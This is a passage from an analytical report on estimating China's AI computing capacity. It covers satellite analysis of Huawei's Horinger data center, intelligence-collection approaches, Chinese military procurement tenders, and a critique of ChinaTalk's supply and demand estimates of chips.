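| Select the AI buildings | Four, in two of the three zones | Cooling units seen on roofs, and Huawei's documents |
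| Convert cooling into power | 286 MW | Units counted in images, then a model built on product specifications |
| Decide which are running | Three | Moving fans, vapour and parked cars |
| Allow for empty racks | 76% occupied | A reported rate for the whole development zone |
| Identify the chips | Nearly all Ascend 910C | Estimated sales and an assumed four-month lag |
| Convert chips into H100e | 0.76 per 910C | Huawei's disclosures |

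Only the count of cooling units and the signs of operation come directly from the satellite images. The entries below the third row don't depend on the images.

Cottier and Bye compared the result with Huawei's total sales, which they estimated at 907,000 910Cs and 600,000 910Bs by the end of March 2026. Horinger would have used about 11% of the 910Cs, which is plausible for one of the company's main sites. This check would catch an absurdly high chip estimate, but it is not independent, because they used the same sales estimates to decide which chips to assume were in the buildings.

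### Which steps drive the interval

The interval is wide. Its lower end is less than half the central estimate, and its upper end is nearly three quarters above it.

By a rough calculation, the cooling model alone could explain much of the interval, especially the upper part. Epoch AI gives a margin of a factor of 1.4 for 80% of its power estimates. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the margin for 90% of them is a factor of about 1.54, or 53,000 to 125,000 H100e at Horinger. The total could hardly fall to 36,000 unless something else were wrong too.

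Empty racks could be part of the explanation. The estimate would rise to about 107,000 H100e if every rack in the three running buildings were full, and fall to about 53,000 if half of them were empty.

Wrong assumptions about which chips a site uses can cause even larger errors. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, a log of changes to the directory, records that on November 6, 2026 the estimate for another Huawei campus, at Wuhu in eastern China, fell from 97,000 to 53,000 H100e. Its estimated power barely changed, from 199 to 197 MW. Epoch AI had previously assumed that the campus ran about 100,000 910Cs, and it replaced most of them in its estimate with a mix of older and newer Huawei chips and Nvidia H20s. Six days later, Cottier and Bye's article still listed Wuhu as one of only two Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, although the revised estimate for Wuhu was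 a third lower than Horinger's.

By comparison, the four-month lag probably matters little. It mainly affects the first building, which opened when Huawei was moving from the 910B to the 910C. That building accounts for 19,000 of the 81,000 H100e, so even if it contained no chips, 62,000 would remain. A small change in the lag would matter more at a site that opened just as its owner switched to a much better chip.

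### The comparison with Colossus 2

Cottier and Bye found that Horinger had about 7% of the compute of SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, then the largest AI data center in the world. On November 27, Epoch AI raised its estimate for Colossus 2 from 1.11 million to 1.475 million H100e. This revision lowered Horinger's share to about 5.5%, although nothing at Horinger had changed.

Horinger has far less compute than Colossus 2, even allowing for the error in the estimate. The top of the interval, 141,000 H100e, is less than a tenth of Colossus 2's compute, and the bottom is about 2%. The gap in IT power is smaller, with Horinger at 14% of Colossus 2's level, because Huawei's chips need about two and a half times as much electricity for the same peak processing speed. An analyst who compared the two sites by cooling equipment alone would therefore make China look much stronger than it is.

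More construction won't necessarily close the gap. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will reach 351 MW and 141,000 H100e in early 2028, when a fifth AI building opens with a newer Huawei chip, the Ascend 950DT. Measured in H100e, the new building would have less compute per megawatt than the existing ones. Epoch AI projects 2.1 million H100e for Colossus 2. One report suggests that the Horinger campus could eventually grow to as many as 50 buildings, but Epoch AI lists that plan as unconfirmed.

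### Two case studies outside China

Satellites are also useful for checking a builder's announcements. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* tests this on a site under construction in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Its owner, Khazna, planned 20 halls of 5 MW each. On October 15, 2024, the company said it had broken ground, and a Sentinel-2 image from the day before shows a new perimeter and disturbed earth.

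Khazna's next claim fits the images less well. On April 21, 2025, it announced that the building's "steel structures" were complete, but an image from April 3 shows unfinished foundations, and the metal supports seem to have neared completion only around August. Khazna may have meant something else by the phrase. The project's schedule also slipped. In October 2024 the company expected the site to be operating by the third quarter of 2025, but by April 2025 it was promising only an "initial project phase" by December 2026.

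This kind of check should work just as well in China, where local governments and companies announce many projects. Many of the sites in Strider's count of Chinese computing centers were not yet operating, and a free satellite image could show whether construction had started.

In the second case study, the analyst identified three substations at the first Colossus, in Memphis. The local utility had published a map listing one at 8 MW and another, then still planned, at 150 MW. The third was about as large as the second, so the analyst inferred that it could also supply about 150 MW. The utility's later announcements roughly confirmed this, though the second substation actually supplied 142 MW.

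Images also revealed unpermitted gas turbines at the site. An aerial survey in April 2025 found 35 turbines, but the available permits covered only 15. After public complaints, the company began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12.

These findings depended on American documents as well as satellite images. The analyst could have seen a third substation without the utility's map, but would have had little basis for a number. The permits were needed to show that 35 turbines were more than allowed. Cooling equipment alone gave a range of about 200 to 500 MW for Colossus, compared with a published capacity of 300 MW. The author had worked on Epoch AI's satellite images, so the study isn't an independent test of the cooling model.

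The Federation of American Scientists concluded that ordinary satellite images are better for following construction than for monitoring a finished site, where little changes except the cars. Images taken before the roof is on may also show the floor layout, and so how many rows of racks will fit. An analyst who starts later needs an archive image from the right time, which may not exist. Archive images are easier to get than new ones, and a recent high-resolution image can cost from hundreds to several thousand dollars.

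### Thermal and radar images

Ordinary satellite images show activity only under certain conditions. Vapour is visible only in some weather, and spinning fans leave ghost images only if the satellite's camera and the speed of the blades allow it. Snow provided a clue at an Alibaba site in Zhangbei, north-west of Beijing. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* (2026) describes an image from December 2025 in which snow lay in the fan openings of some chillers. Warm air from a running chiller would have melted the snow, so those chillers were probably off.

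A thermal camera measures heat directly and works at night. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal drone images to determine whether a data center is running. In December 2025, SynMax, which sells monitoring of industrial projects, flew thermal drones over two campuses in Ashburn, Virginia. Its *Vulcan Holiday Update* reports that the company changed the status of projects where the heat readings disagreed with its records. This was a small test by a vendor, but it suggests that even professionals who track data centers can be wrong about whether one is running.

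Foreign analysts can't easily fly drones over Inner Mongolia, so for Chinese sites they need thermal satellites, which show less detail. HotSat-2, which the British company SatVu launched in March 2026, has pixels 3.5 metres across, each covering about 136 times the area of a 30-centimetre pixel. Its images might show that one building is warm and its neighbour cold, but analysts couldn't use them to count the fans. The Federation of American Scientists expects heat from walls, roofs, chillers and substations to be visible at this resolution, but leaves testing this to future research.

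If it works, a thermal satellite could improve one of the weaker parts of the Horinger estimate. Repeated images might show whether a building stays warm all year and whether it gets warmer as Huawei fills the racks. Estimating megawatts from these images would be harder, because surface temperature also depends on wind, sunlight and other weather, and evaporative cooling towers carry off much of the heat as vapour.

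Radar satellites send out microwave pulses and record the echoes, so they work through cloud and in the dark. Their main benefit would be a steadier record of construction, especially in the cloudy parts of southern China, where ordinary images may be useless for weeks. Radar is good at showing metal structures and changes in the ground between two passes. It doesn't measure heat, so it provides little evidence of whether a finished data center is busy. The Federation's study lists radar as another subject for future research, and published work on AI data centers still relies mainly on ordinary images.

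### Chips, tenants and workloads

None of these sensors can show which chips are inside a closed building. Epoch AI's directory lists two Chinese sites with almost the same power, Horinger at 170 MW and Zhangbei at 169 MW, but Horinger has two and a half times as much estimated compute. Epoch AI puts Zhangbei at only 32,000 H100e because it assumes that Alibaba filled the site with Nvidia's H20s, which are slow by this measure.

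| Site | IT power | Chips that Epoch AI infers | H100e | H100e per MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VNET Bayin Ulanqab | 221 MW | Ascend 910C | 108,000 | 489 |
| Huawei Horinger | 170 MW | Nearly all Ascend 910C | 81,000 | 476 |
| Huawei Wuhu | 197 MW | H20 and several Ascend models | 53,000 | 269 |
| Alibaba Zhangbei | 169 MW | H20 | 32,000 | 189 |
| Colossus 2 (United States) | 1,246 MW | Mostly Nvidia B300 | 1,475,000 | 1,184 |

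If Alibaba had somehow filled Zhangbei with 910Cs, the site would have about as much compute as Horinger and would look the same from above.

The tenant is just as hard to identify. The largest Chinese site in the table belongs to VNET, one of the landlords with shares listed in the United States, and is in Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) names ByteDance as both owner and user of the chips, but marks both "speculative". If the chips belong to another company, the assumption that they are 910Cs weakens too. Epoch AI cut its estimate for the site on two consecutive days in early December, from 123,000 to 108,000 H100e in total, though its latest high-resolution image was from May.

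The images show little about workload beyond, at most, that a site is using power. VNET has described the Ulanqab campus as oriented towards large language models and handling requests related to training. This is useful, but VNET wants to attract AI customers. At Horinger, Cottier and Bye expect a diverse set of users and applications.

### Chinese sites in Epoch AI's directory

The directory covered 99 sites at the end of November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data centers*. At least four were in China: Horinger, Wuhu, Bayin Ulanqab and Zhangbei. Together these four have about 274,000 H100 equivalents of computing power, a tenth of ChinaTalk's estimate for the whole country. Worldwide, by contrast, the directory covers nearly half of AI compute.

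The directory lists few Chinese sites partly because it began with American ones. When Epoch AI opened it in November 2025, all 13 sites were in the United States. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* records 86 sites by mid-September 2026, and Globaia counted three Chinese sites among them. Globaia attributes the low number to the limits of what open sources can verify and warns against reading it as a measure of where compute is being built.

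Cottier and Bye searched broadly across China's major data center hubs and examined several of the biggest candidates in depth. Epoch AI also accepts smaller sites abroad than in the United States to make its coverage more balanced, so neglect of Chinese sites is no longer the main problem. But a Chinese site takes more work to confirm than an American one, because Epoch AI has to rely mainly on images, company statements and estimates of chip supply instead of permits. Epoch AI also leaves out most data centers that opened before 2024.

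Epoch AI also knows more about China than it publishes. It keeps a separate database of computing clusters, based mainly on company disclosures and news reports. According to Epoch AI's *GPU clusters*, the public version gives full details for clusters elsewhere but removes the identities of those in mainland China and rounds their figures to one significant digit. Readers can therefore learn that a Chinese cluster exists and roughly how large it is, but the public data don't show them where to look for it in satellite images.

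## What can intelligence agencies learn that satellites cannot?

In February 2026 a senior official in the Trump administration said that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Blackwells, Nvidia's most advanced chips, which American policy keeps out of China. According to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026), the official added that the chips were probably in DeepSeek's data center in Inner Mongolia. The United States also expected DeepSeek to remove technical indicators that might reveal its use of the chips.

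That statement names a user, a type of chip and a purpose, none of which a satellite image can show. The official wouldn't say how the government knew. The source could have been an intercepted message, an employee or a chip dealer, and outsiders can't check the claim.

How much American intelligence agencies can learn is classified. Government analysts can buy the same images and read the same documents as Epoch AI or Strider, so governments know at least as much as public estimates show. They could know much more about a few important sites and almost nothing more about the rest.

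Each of the other ways to collect information suits different questions about a site:

| Method | What it could establish | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity data | Size and activity, sometimes existence | Grid records, or a sensor on the supply |
| Intercepted communications | Chips, users and plans | A point on the messages' route, and a way to read them |
| Access to computer networks | Chips, users and workloads in detail | A way into the systems of the operator, a supplier or a customer |
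| Physical measurement | Existence and activity, roughly size | Sensors close to the site |
| Human sources | Potentially all seven facts | Someone who knows and will talk |

The table describes what each method can do in principle. How well any of them has worked against Chinese data centers is secret.

### Electricity data

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways to monitor a data center's electricity use. A government can obtain the grid's data through espionage or use devices that measure activity on the grid.

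Either would improve on a count of cooling units, which shows how much power a site could use rather than how much it does use. By Epoch AI's usual ratios, a site with 170 MW of IT power, like Horinger, should draw between 122 and 204 MW on average. Meter readings far below that range would suggest empty racks or idle chips. Such readings would be a better guide to how much of the site is in use than the zone-wide occupancy rate that Epoch AI used.

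Wasil and colleagues think that an analyst could roughly estimate the number of calculations a site performed from the energy it used, but that such coarse measurements may reveal only large violations of an agreement. The estimate depends on which chips the site runs, so even a perfect meter reading would leave a wide range of possible totals.

Electricity data might also reveal an unknown site. Economists have compared China's reported growth with its energy consumption and suggested that the growth figures were exaggerated. An intelligence agency could similarly compare a district's electricity consumption with the needs of its known factories and homes to look for unexplained demand. Smaller sites would be much harder to detect this way.

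State-owned companies run China's grid, so the government can restrict access to its records or have a data center listed as a smelter. It can also build the data center at a power plant so that the electricity never crosses the public grid, an evasion that Wasil and colleagues mention. The internal records that an agency might steal would be harder to falsify than published ones, because grid operators need to know the true load to balance supply and demand.

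### Intercepted communications

Most of the traffic in an AI data center stays inside the building, where chips exchange data over short cables during training, so an interceptor elsewhere can't collect it. People's messages are more useful, such as a purchasing manager discussing deliveries, an engineer complaining about faulty chips, or a customer asking when a training run will finish. A few such messages could establish which chips a site has and who rents them.

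To intercept communications, an agency needs access to some part of their route. Radio and satellite signals travel through the air, and international calls and emails pass through other countries, but messages between two Chinese cities may travel only through fibre-optic cables inside China. A company that buys chips through foreign dealers or has offices abroad is therefore more exposed to interception than a military institute that deals only with domestic suppliers.

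Encryption can hide the content of communications, though often not who contacted whom, when and how much data they sent. The Chinese armed forces are trying to strengthen their encryption. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), a study of Chinese military tenders published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), found a request for tools to test encryption designed to resist quantum computers.

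An agency also needs people who understand what it collects. *Meeting the China Challenge* (Stromecki, 2023), a paper published by MITRE, an American non-profit that does research for the government, reported that US intelligence agencies had too little expertise and language ability on China. It attributed this partly to a lag in education and partly to counterintelligence concerns, which can make it hard to hire the people who know the country best. Machine translation has improved a great deal since 2023, so language is probably less of an obstacle now, but analysts still need expertise to judge which translated messages matter.

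### Access to computer networks

A large data center usually runs scheduling software that assigns jobs to chips and records who ran what, on how many chips and for how long. An intruder who copied those records could answer most of the questions that a satellite analyst cannot. The intruder might even be able to separate training from inference, since one job that occupies thousands of chips for weeks looks different from millions of short requests.

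An intruder needs a way in, such as a software flaw, a stolen password or a compromised supplier. Foreign software may help, because an outsider can obtain a copy and study it for flaws. Strider found that a center in Chengdu was using 22 pieces of American software. This may make the center easier to break into, but the finding also gives Chinese officials a reason to replace the software.

A cautious operator can disconnect its most sensitive machines from outside networks. It can also hunt for intruders, and the tenders show that the Chinese military wants to get better at this. Probasco and colleagues found requests for systems to detect intrusions and for AI tools to find backdoors, hidden ways into a program. In one tender, the military sought an "active cyber defense" platform that would trace attackers and lure them into honeypots, decoy systems where the defender can watch what they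 do.

Decoys can mislead an agency as well as deny it access. An agency that unknowingly copies a false job log may trust it more than a sound satellite estimate because the log looks so precise. However, the tenders concern military networks, so they provide little evidence of how well a commercial landlord in Inner Mongolia protects its systems.

Intrusion can also be mistaken for preparation for sabotage, a risk that satellite photography doesn't carry. Someone who can read a data center's control systems may also be able to disrupt them. If Chinese defenders found American code there, they would have trouble telling whether it was meant to count chips or shut them down.

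### Physical measurement

Data centers affect their surroundings in ways that instruments can measure. They give off heat, their fans and pumps vibrate, and the cables that supply them produce magnetic fields. A sensor near a power line could in principle estimate the current from the field, and the current gives the power:

power = √3 × voltage × current

This is the standard formula for a three-phase line, without a small correction for timing differences between voltage and current. At 220 kilovolts, a 200 MW load draws about 525 amperes. If the current fell by half overnight and recovered in the morning, the analyst would learn of a change in the site's activity that a midday photograph couldn't show.

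These methods work poorly at a distance because the magnetic fields of the three conductors largely cancel out a short way from the line, and vibrations fade into the noise of traffic and other machinery. A foreign agency would have to place its equipment close to the site, in a country where it can't operate freely, then retrieve the data unnoticed. Several lines or generators on the site would make the readings harder to interpret. Even a good measurement would not show who rents the chips.

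Scher and Thiergart suggest using geophysical sensing to detect underground construction, but this has the same problem if it needs instruments on the ground. These methods look more promising under an agreement that lets inspectors install sensors openly.

### Human sources

People can supply information that no sensor can, including a company's intentions. Wasil and colleagues list employees, contractors and local residents as possible informants, and each would know different things. A villager may have seen the power lines go up. An electrician may know the load, and the technician who fills the racks knows which chips they hold. A sales manager may be the only one who knows the tenant's name, and a researcher at another company may be the only one who knows the purpose of a training run.

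Wasil and colleagues suggest that governments encourage informants with money, legal protection and anonymous channels. They cite the American securities regulator, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties that result from their information. The comparison is weak for China because a Chinese engineer who describes a data center to a foreign government risks prosecution as a spy, while the law protects an American banker who reports a fraud. Wasil and colleagues recognize that a determined state might stop employees from contacting anyone, and propose regular in-person interviews, which China would have to agree to.

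Without such an agreement, a source and a foreign intelligence officer have to communicate under heavy surveillance. Stromecki warned that China had honed its surveillance on its own citizens and was extending it abroad, forcing American collectors to change how they work. Stromecki called this change difficult, slow and expensive.

Some of the tenders that Probasco and colleagues studied show how a source might attract attention. One was for a system that would score personnel by the risky websites they had registered on, including gambling, online loan and adult sites. Such habits can expose a person to extortion, so they interest foreign recruiters as well as security officers. Several projects would monitor attempts to reach foreign content and the use of VPNs, which encrypt a connection and can hide its destination. The tenders don't make clear whether the targets are soldiers, civilians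 or foreign spies.

A state can also limit the damage from any one informant by keeping teams small and telling each person little. Human reporting can easily stop or become unreliable, because a source may change jobs, get caught, lie for money, or start working for the other side. Satellites will keep passing over Horinger, but an agency that loses a good source inside a company may have no other.

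### What Chinese military tenders reveal

Some of the best public evidence about military users comes from the Chinese armed forces themselves. Probasco and colleagues collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) published in 2023 and 2024. They used keyword searches and a language model to pick these out of a larger set, and had a language model translate them. They then read a large subset themselves, checking the Chinese text where they relied on it.

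The PLA probably published such specific requests to reach commercial companies outside the traditional defence industry. One request was for a way to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others were for help finding ships and submarines, choosing targets and generating deepfakes. Most had small budgets, and many allowed only three to six months, so Probasco and colleagues think they were often experiments.

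A request doesn't show that anyone delivered a working system. The collection excludes classified tenders and contains no requests for major weapons. Others would also find it hard to check, because the documents have since disappeared from the web and Probasco and colleagues chose not to cite individual ones. An agency that copied the documents before they disappeared has a record that a new researcher can't easily rebuild.

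Award notices are better evidence of a purchase because they name a winner. CSET's *China's AI Arsenal* (2026) cites related research that used 2,857 award notices from the same two years.

The tenders also show some of the chips that buyers want. In May 2025, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory, a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen H100s, which American rules bar from China. It wanted to use them with DeepSeek and Alibaba models to research electromagnetic and infrared modelling. A tender from July 2024 sought 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer, from a supplier that could also provide older Nvidia chips. The Observatory has found hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed hardware since 2023, but says it can't assess the scale of military use.

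*PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes a broader search by WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese businesses. The search covered more than 3,800 military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025, over 540 of which name a particular AI chip. Nvidia's A100, which the United States barred from China in October 2022, appears in 177 records. One cyber unit required its servers to run hashcat, a password-cracking program. That requirement identifies the workload more precisely than any of the physical methods could.

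WireScreen also found that military buyers often wanted Nvidia chips inside approved Chinese-brand servers, so that the purchase looked domestic. A search for American brand names could miss some of these purchases. Other units rent processing time from a commercial company, so the chips never enter a military building.

Nvidia disputes that any of this matters much. Its spokesman, John Rizzo, told *The New York Times* that advanced AI systems usually use at least a hundred thousand chips, far more than the tenders request (Tom's Hardware, *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips even post Washington export controls*). The largest contract in WireScreen's collection supports his point about scale. The National University of Defense Technology paid about $55 million for a cluster of 474 servers. Even with eight AI chips in each, the cluster would have about 3,800 chips, roughly 3%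 of the number Epoch AI estimates at Horinger.

A military that uses a model someone else has trained needs far fewer chips than the company that trained it. Sixteen H100s may be plenty for a laboratory, even though they are a negligible share of China's total. The tenders are therefore most useful for learning who wants AI and for what, and are almost no help in estimating how much compute China has.

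The US government can also obtain relevant records from American companies without spying. *Nvidia helped DeepSeek hone AI models later used by China's military* (Nellis, 2026) describes documents that a House committee got from Nvidia. The committee's chairman said they showed that Nvidia had given DeepSeek extensive technical assistance. This method works only while Chinese developers depend on American suppliers.

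### The CIA's work on Chinese AI

On December 8, 2026, *The Washington Post* reported that the CIA had begun sharing top-secret intelligence about Chinese AI with leading American developers. One current and two former officials confirmed it, according to TechSpot's *The CIA is now briefing OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on China's AI* (2026). One of the former officials said a new CIA unit ran the program, and the current official said Congress knew about it. Officials named OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's AI company as recipients, but the newspaper couldn't confirm which companies take part or how detailed the material is. The CIA declined to comment.

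According to *China ‘gravely concerned’ by report of CIA intelligence for US AI labs* (Stan, 2026), the CIA's briefings for US AI labs cover China's AI strategy, where it is advancing or struggling, and which American technologies its spies are after. That implies the CIA has fairly good information about at least some Chinese developers. It doesn't show that the CIA can count China's chips or find its data centers.

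Officials rarely discuss their spying targets in public. But Raw Story's *CIA smashes decades-old taboo by sharing top-secret intel with private companies* (2026) reports that the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, had already said in September that the agency had expanded its spying to include Chinese firms that work on AI and computer chips.

American rules restrict the purpose of this spying more than its targets. President Obama's 2014 directive barred intelligence collection meant to benefit American companies. Under President Biden's 2022 order on electronic surveillance, it is "not a legitimate objective" to collect foreign trade secrets to give American companies a competitive advantage. Neither has stopped the CIA from studying other countries' technological progress or their evasion of sanctions, which it has done for decades. Estimating Huawei's chip output for officials who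 set export controls would continue that work. Giving the same estimate to one of Huawei's competitors is harder to defend, and the CIA wouldn't tell the *Post* how its briefings fit with Biden's order.

Intelligence agencies have shared information with companies before. During the Cold War the CIA stole Soviet weapons plans and passed them to American defence contractors, and agencies regularly warn companies about attempts to hack them. David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA, argued in *Foreign Affairs* in October that the United States should drop its ban on economic espionage entirely. Supporters of a change point out that Chinese spies have passed American technology to Chinese companies for years. The older objection was that giving secrets to chosen companies distorts the domestic market.

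China's government objects to both the spying and the sharing. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokeswoman, said on December 9 that it was "gravely concerned", and accused American agencies of treating competition as a security issue and stealing trade secrets. After Ellis's remarks in September, Global Times' *CIA seeks to use all aspects of spying against China* (2026) had argued that, by the CIA's logic, anything in which China becomes competitive could count as a threat that justifies surveillance. The newspaper belongs to the Communist Party and its complaint omits China's own espionage, but the worry about an ever wider definition of security is reasonable.

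Public disclosure may also make collection harder. A Chinese AI company that reads about the CIA's new unit has reason to vet its staff, restrict access to its systems and say less on the phone. If an American developer acted too visibly on information from a briefing, China might work out its source.

### Public assessments of the gaps

American agencies and committees have published much about Chinese AI in 2026, but mostly on subjects other than China's computing and infrastructure. Kelley (2026), in *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*, covered a September warning from the National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency about distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*, reported that former officials told the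 House Intelligence Committee in July that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology. Their testimony described a gap in protecting American secrets, which is only indirect evidence of how well the agencies see into China.

Stromecki's paper is more relevant, though it predates most of the current data center boom. It concluded that American intelligence still concentrated on military threats and needed to work more on economics, supply chains and new technology, largely using open sources. The CIA's expansion into AI and chip companies suggests the agency has since moved in that direction.

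Officials who discuss Chinese chips in public remain vague. On December 5 the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, welcomed congressional scrutiny of Nvidia over concerns that its advanced chips may have reached China (The News International, *CIA chief John Ratcliffe backs Nvidia investigation, warning of China's AI ambitions*, 2026). In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and its partners released a joint report on Chinese models. None of its five public findings is about how much compute China has. The report also has a classified annex, so some members of Congress have read more than the public can.

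## How many AI chips does China have?

In spring 2026 ChinaTalk published two estimates of China's AI compute, by writers who didn't compare results until both had finished. Aqib Zakaria counted the chips that Chinese companies had bought, smuggled, made or rented. Nick Corvino estimated how many chips China's AI systems would need for the work they do. Both arrived at about 2.8 million H100e. Zakaria's count is more useful, partly because it roughly agrees with China's official totals for chips inside the country. Corvino's result depends so heavily on one guess that its agreement with Zakaria's is weak evidence for either estimate.

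### ChinaTalk's count of the supply

| Source of compute | Central estimate (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chips from Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

Zakaria is most confident about legal imports, because the sellers are listed companies whose filings show much of what they sold to China. Before the American export controls of October 2022, China likely bought about 198,000 of Nvidia's A100s, equivalent to 62,000 H100e. Nvidia then sold China the A800 and H800, which had slower connections to other chips, until new rules stopped those sales a year later. An H800 calculates as fast as an H100, so China's 116,000 H800s count as 116,000 H100e. China bought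 nearly 13 times as many H20s as H800s, but the H20s add less than twice as much computing power. Chips from AMD, another American designer, add about 22,000 H100e. Zakaria left out pending orders for H200s.

Huawei accounts for over three quarters of the domestic total in H100e, with about 600,000 Ascend 910Bs and 650,000 of the faster 910Cs. Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, comes next with 470,000 chips, but they are slow and add only 70,500 H100e. Cambricon's 170,000 chips add 44,000 H100e, and seven smaller makers together add about 89,000 H100e. Zakaria omitted a few companies that publish no specifications.

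Chinese chips may perform worse than their specifications suggest. In Zakaria's figures, a 910C equals 0.77 H100e, but McGuire reports that DeepSeek's researchers found it performed only 60% as well as an H100. At that rate, the domestic total would fall by about 109,000 H100e, which is well within Zakaria's range.

The figures for smuggled and rented chips come from simulations whose inputs are partly guesses, and they account for most of the uncertainty. The rented chips are also outside China, so their owners or governments could cut off access. Without the rented chips, the count is 1.82 million H100e.

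Zakaria's overall range appears too wide. The four lower ends add up to 1.75 million and the four upper ends to 4.8 million, almost exactly the published range. The total would reach either end only if all four estimates were far off in the same direction. If the errors were unrelated, a 90% range would be roughly 2.2 to 4.0 million. The wider range might still be prudent, because Zakaria didn't subtract burned-out chips, and a single new smuggling case raised the median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e.

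### ChinaTalk's estimate from demand

Corvino first estimated how much compute China needs for inference at any moment. One of the larger items was business customers, whose software sends requests to AI models. OpenAI had disclosed that about 200 organisations each used more than a trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a year, and about 9,000 used more than 10 billion. If each used only the minimum, and one H100e processed 0.8 million tokens per hour, OpenAI's business customers would keep about 41,000 H100e busy. Corvino added guesses for other American suppliers and assumed that Chinese demand was about 40% of the American total, which gave 50,000 H100e.

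Casual users add little to the total. Corvino estimated that 300 million people who send a few short queries a day need only about 1,000 H100e in total. Systems that recommend videos and products need perhaps 30,000. Surveillance, military and industrial uses need another 45,000, but Corvino is least confident in this figure because there is almost no public evidence of military use.

All these uses came to 237,000 H100e running continuously. Since chips that serve users are idle for part of the day, Corvino divided by 55%:

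237,000 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 431,000 H100e

For training, Corvino started from DeepSeek's statement that its V3 model took 2.788 million hours of H800 time, and raised that by half on the theory that Chinese developers understate what they use. Corvino then allowed for several training runs a year at five major companies, with smaller amounts for other developers, the state and the armed forces. The total was 298 million H100e-hours a year, equivalent to about 71 of the adjusted DeepSeek runs. If training chips work for four months a year at 80% utilisation, each supplies 2,336 hours:

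298 million ÷ 2,336 ≈ 128,000 H100e

The two pools add up to about 558,000 H100e, which Corvino calls the fewest chips that could do all this work. Corvino then assumed that only 20% of all the chips China has bought are in use at any moment, because some are in transit, in reserve or waiting for installation:

558,000 ÷ 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million H100e

The result is 5.6 million at 10%, the low end of the range Corvino considers plausible, and 1.9 million at 30%. Corvino writes that each percentage point changes the result by about 186,000, but that is an average over the whole range. Near 20%, each point changes the result by about 140,000, while going from 10% to 11% lowers it by half a million.

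### Whether the method counts idle chips twice

Corvino's last division, by 20%, seems to count some idle chips twice. One reason given for it is idle training hardware, but the pool of 128,000 training chips already includes those that sit idle for eight months a year. The inference pool has the same problem, because the division by 55% already allowed for its idle chips.

A small correction, adding the training pool after the last division instead of before it, lowers the central result to 2.3 million. But if 20% is the share of all chips that are busy at a given moment, as Corvino defines it, the calculation should include only busy chips. Training keeps an average of 34,000 H100e busy over the year (298 million hours divided by 8,760), and inference brings the total to 271,000. Dividing this by 20% gives about 1.4 million, half the published figure.

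| Share of all chips in use | As published | Training pool added afterwards | Busy chips only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.6 million | 4.4 million | 2.7 million |
| 20% | 2.8 million | 2.3 million | 1.4 million |
| 30% | 1.9 million | 1.6 million | 0.9 million |

The published total therefore implies that fewer than 10% of China's chips are busy at any moment, which is below the bottom of Corvino's range. Reading the 20% as the share of chips in regular service, busy or not, would avoid this problem, but it is hard to believe that four fifths of China's chips are in transit, in reserve or not yet working when the country's leading developers complain that they can't get enough.

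*China’s intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026) gives a higher official figure, a utilisation rate of 71.4% for computing facilities nationwide. This doesn't show what share of AI chips is in use, because the rate is for racks, which can be full of idle chips, and it covers ordinary computing as well as AI.

### How much the match is worth

The agreement between the two ChinaTalk estimates is weak evidence that either is right, because any total from 1.9 to 5.6 million would have fitted the demand method at some utilisation rate that Corvino considers plausible. The writers worked separately, which kept them from copying each other but didn't make the assumed 20% utilisation rate more accurate. Corvino acknowledges that both results could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out.

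The two totals also cover different chips. Zakaria's includes 1,026,000 H100e of rented chips, while Corvino's utilisation rate applies to chips China has purchased. Without the rented chips, Zakaria's total is about a million lower than Corvino's. Some of the work Corvino counted probably runs on rented chips too, which would reduce the number China needs to own.

The demand estimate is still useful as a rough lower limit and as a list of what analysts would need to know. It also shows that a few large business customers can use more computing power than hundreds of millions of casual users, so a chatbot's popularity is a poor guide to how many chips its owner has.

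### China's official totals

The Chinese government publishes a national total for "intelligent computing", or computing used for AI. It gives the figure in exaflops (EFLOPS) or petaflops (PFLOPS), with 1,000 petaflops to an exaflop. According to CCPIT's *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026), the National Data Administration's total for the end of 2025 was 1.59 million petaflops, or 1,590 exaflops. This is the official figure closest in time to Zakaria's count, and a reader commenting on the article asked whether it affected the estimate.

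As with Strider's totals, the conversion depends on the number format. An H100 can do 989 trillion calculations a second with 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion with 8-bit ones. The same official total therefore has two possible meanings:

16-bit: 1,590 × 10¹⁸ ÷ (0.989 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.61 million H100e

8-bit: 1,590 × 10¹⁸ ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 0.80 million H100e

The official statistics probably measure computing power at 16-bit precision. Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*, labels the June 2025 total as FP16, the usual abbreviation for 16-bit, and CGTN (2026) does the same for the March 2026 total. Other reports don't state the format, including Gu (2025), *China's intelligent computing power ranks among the world's top*, which gives the same June 2025 figure.

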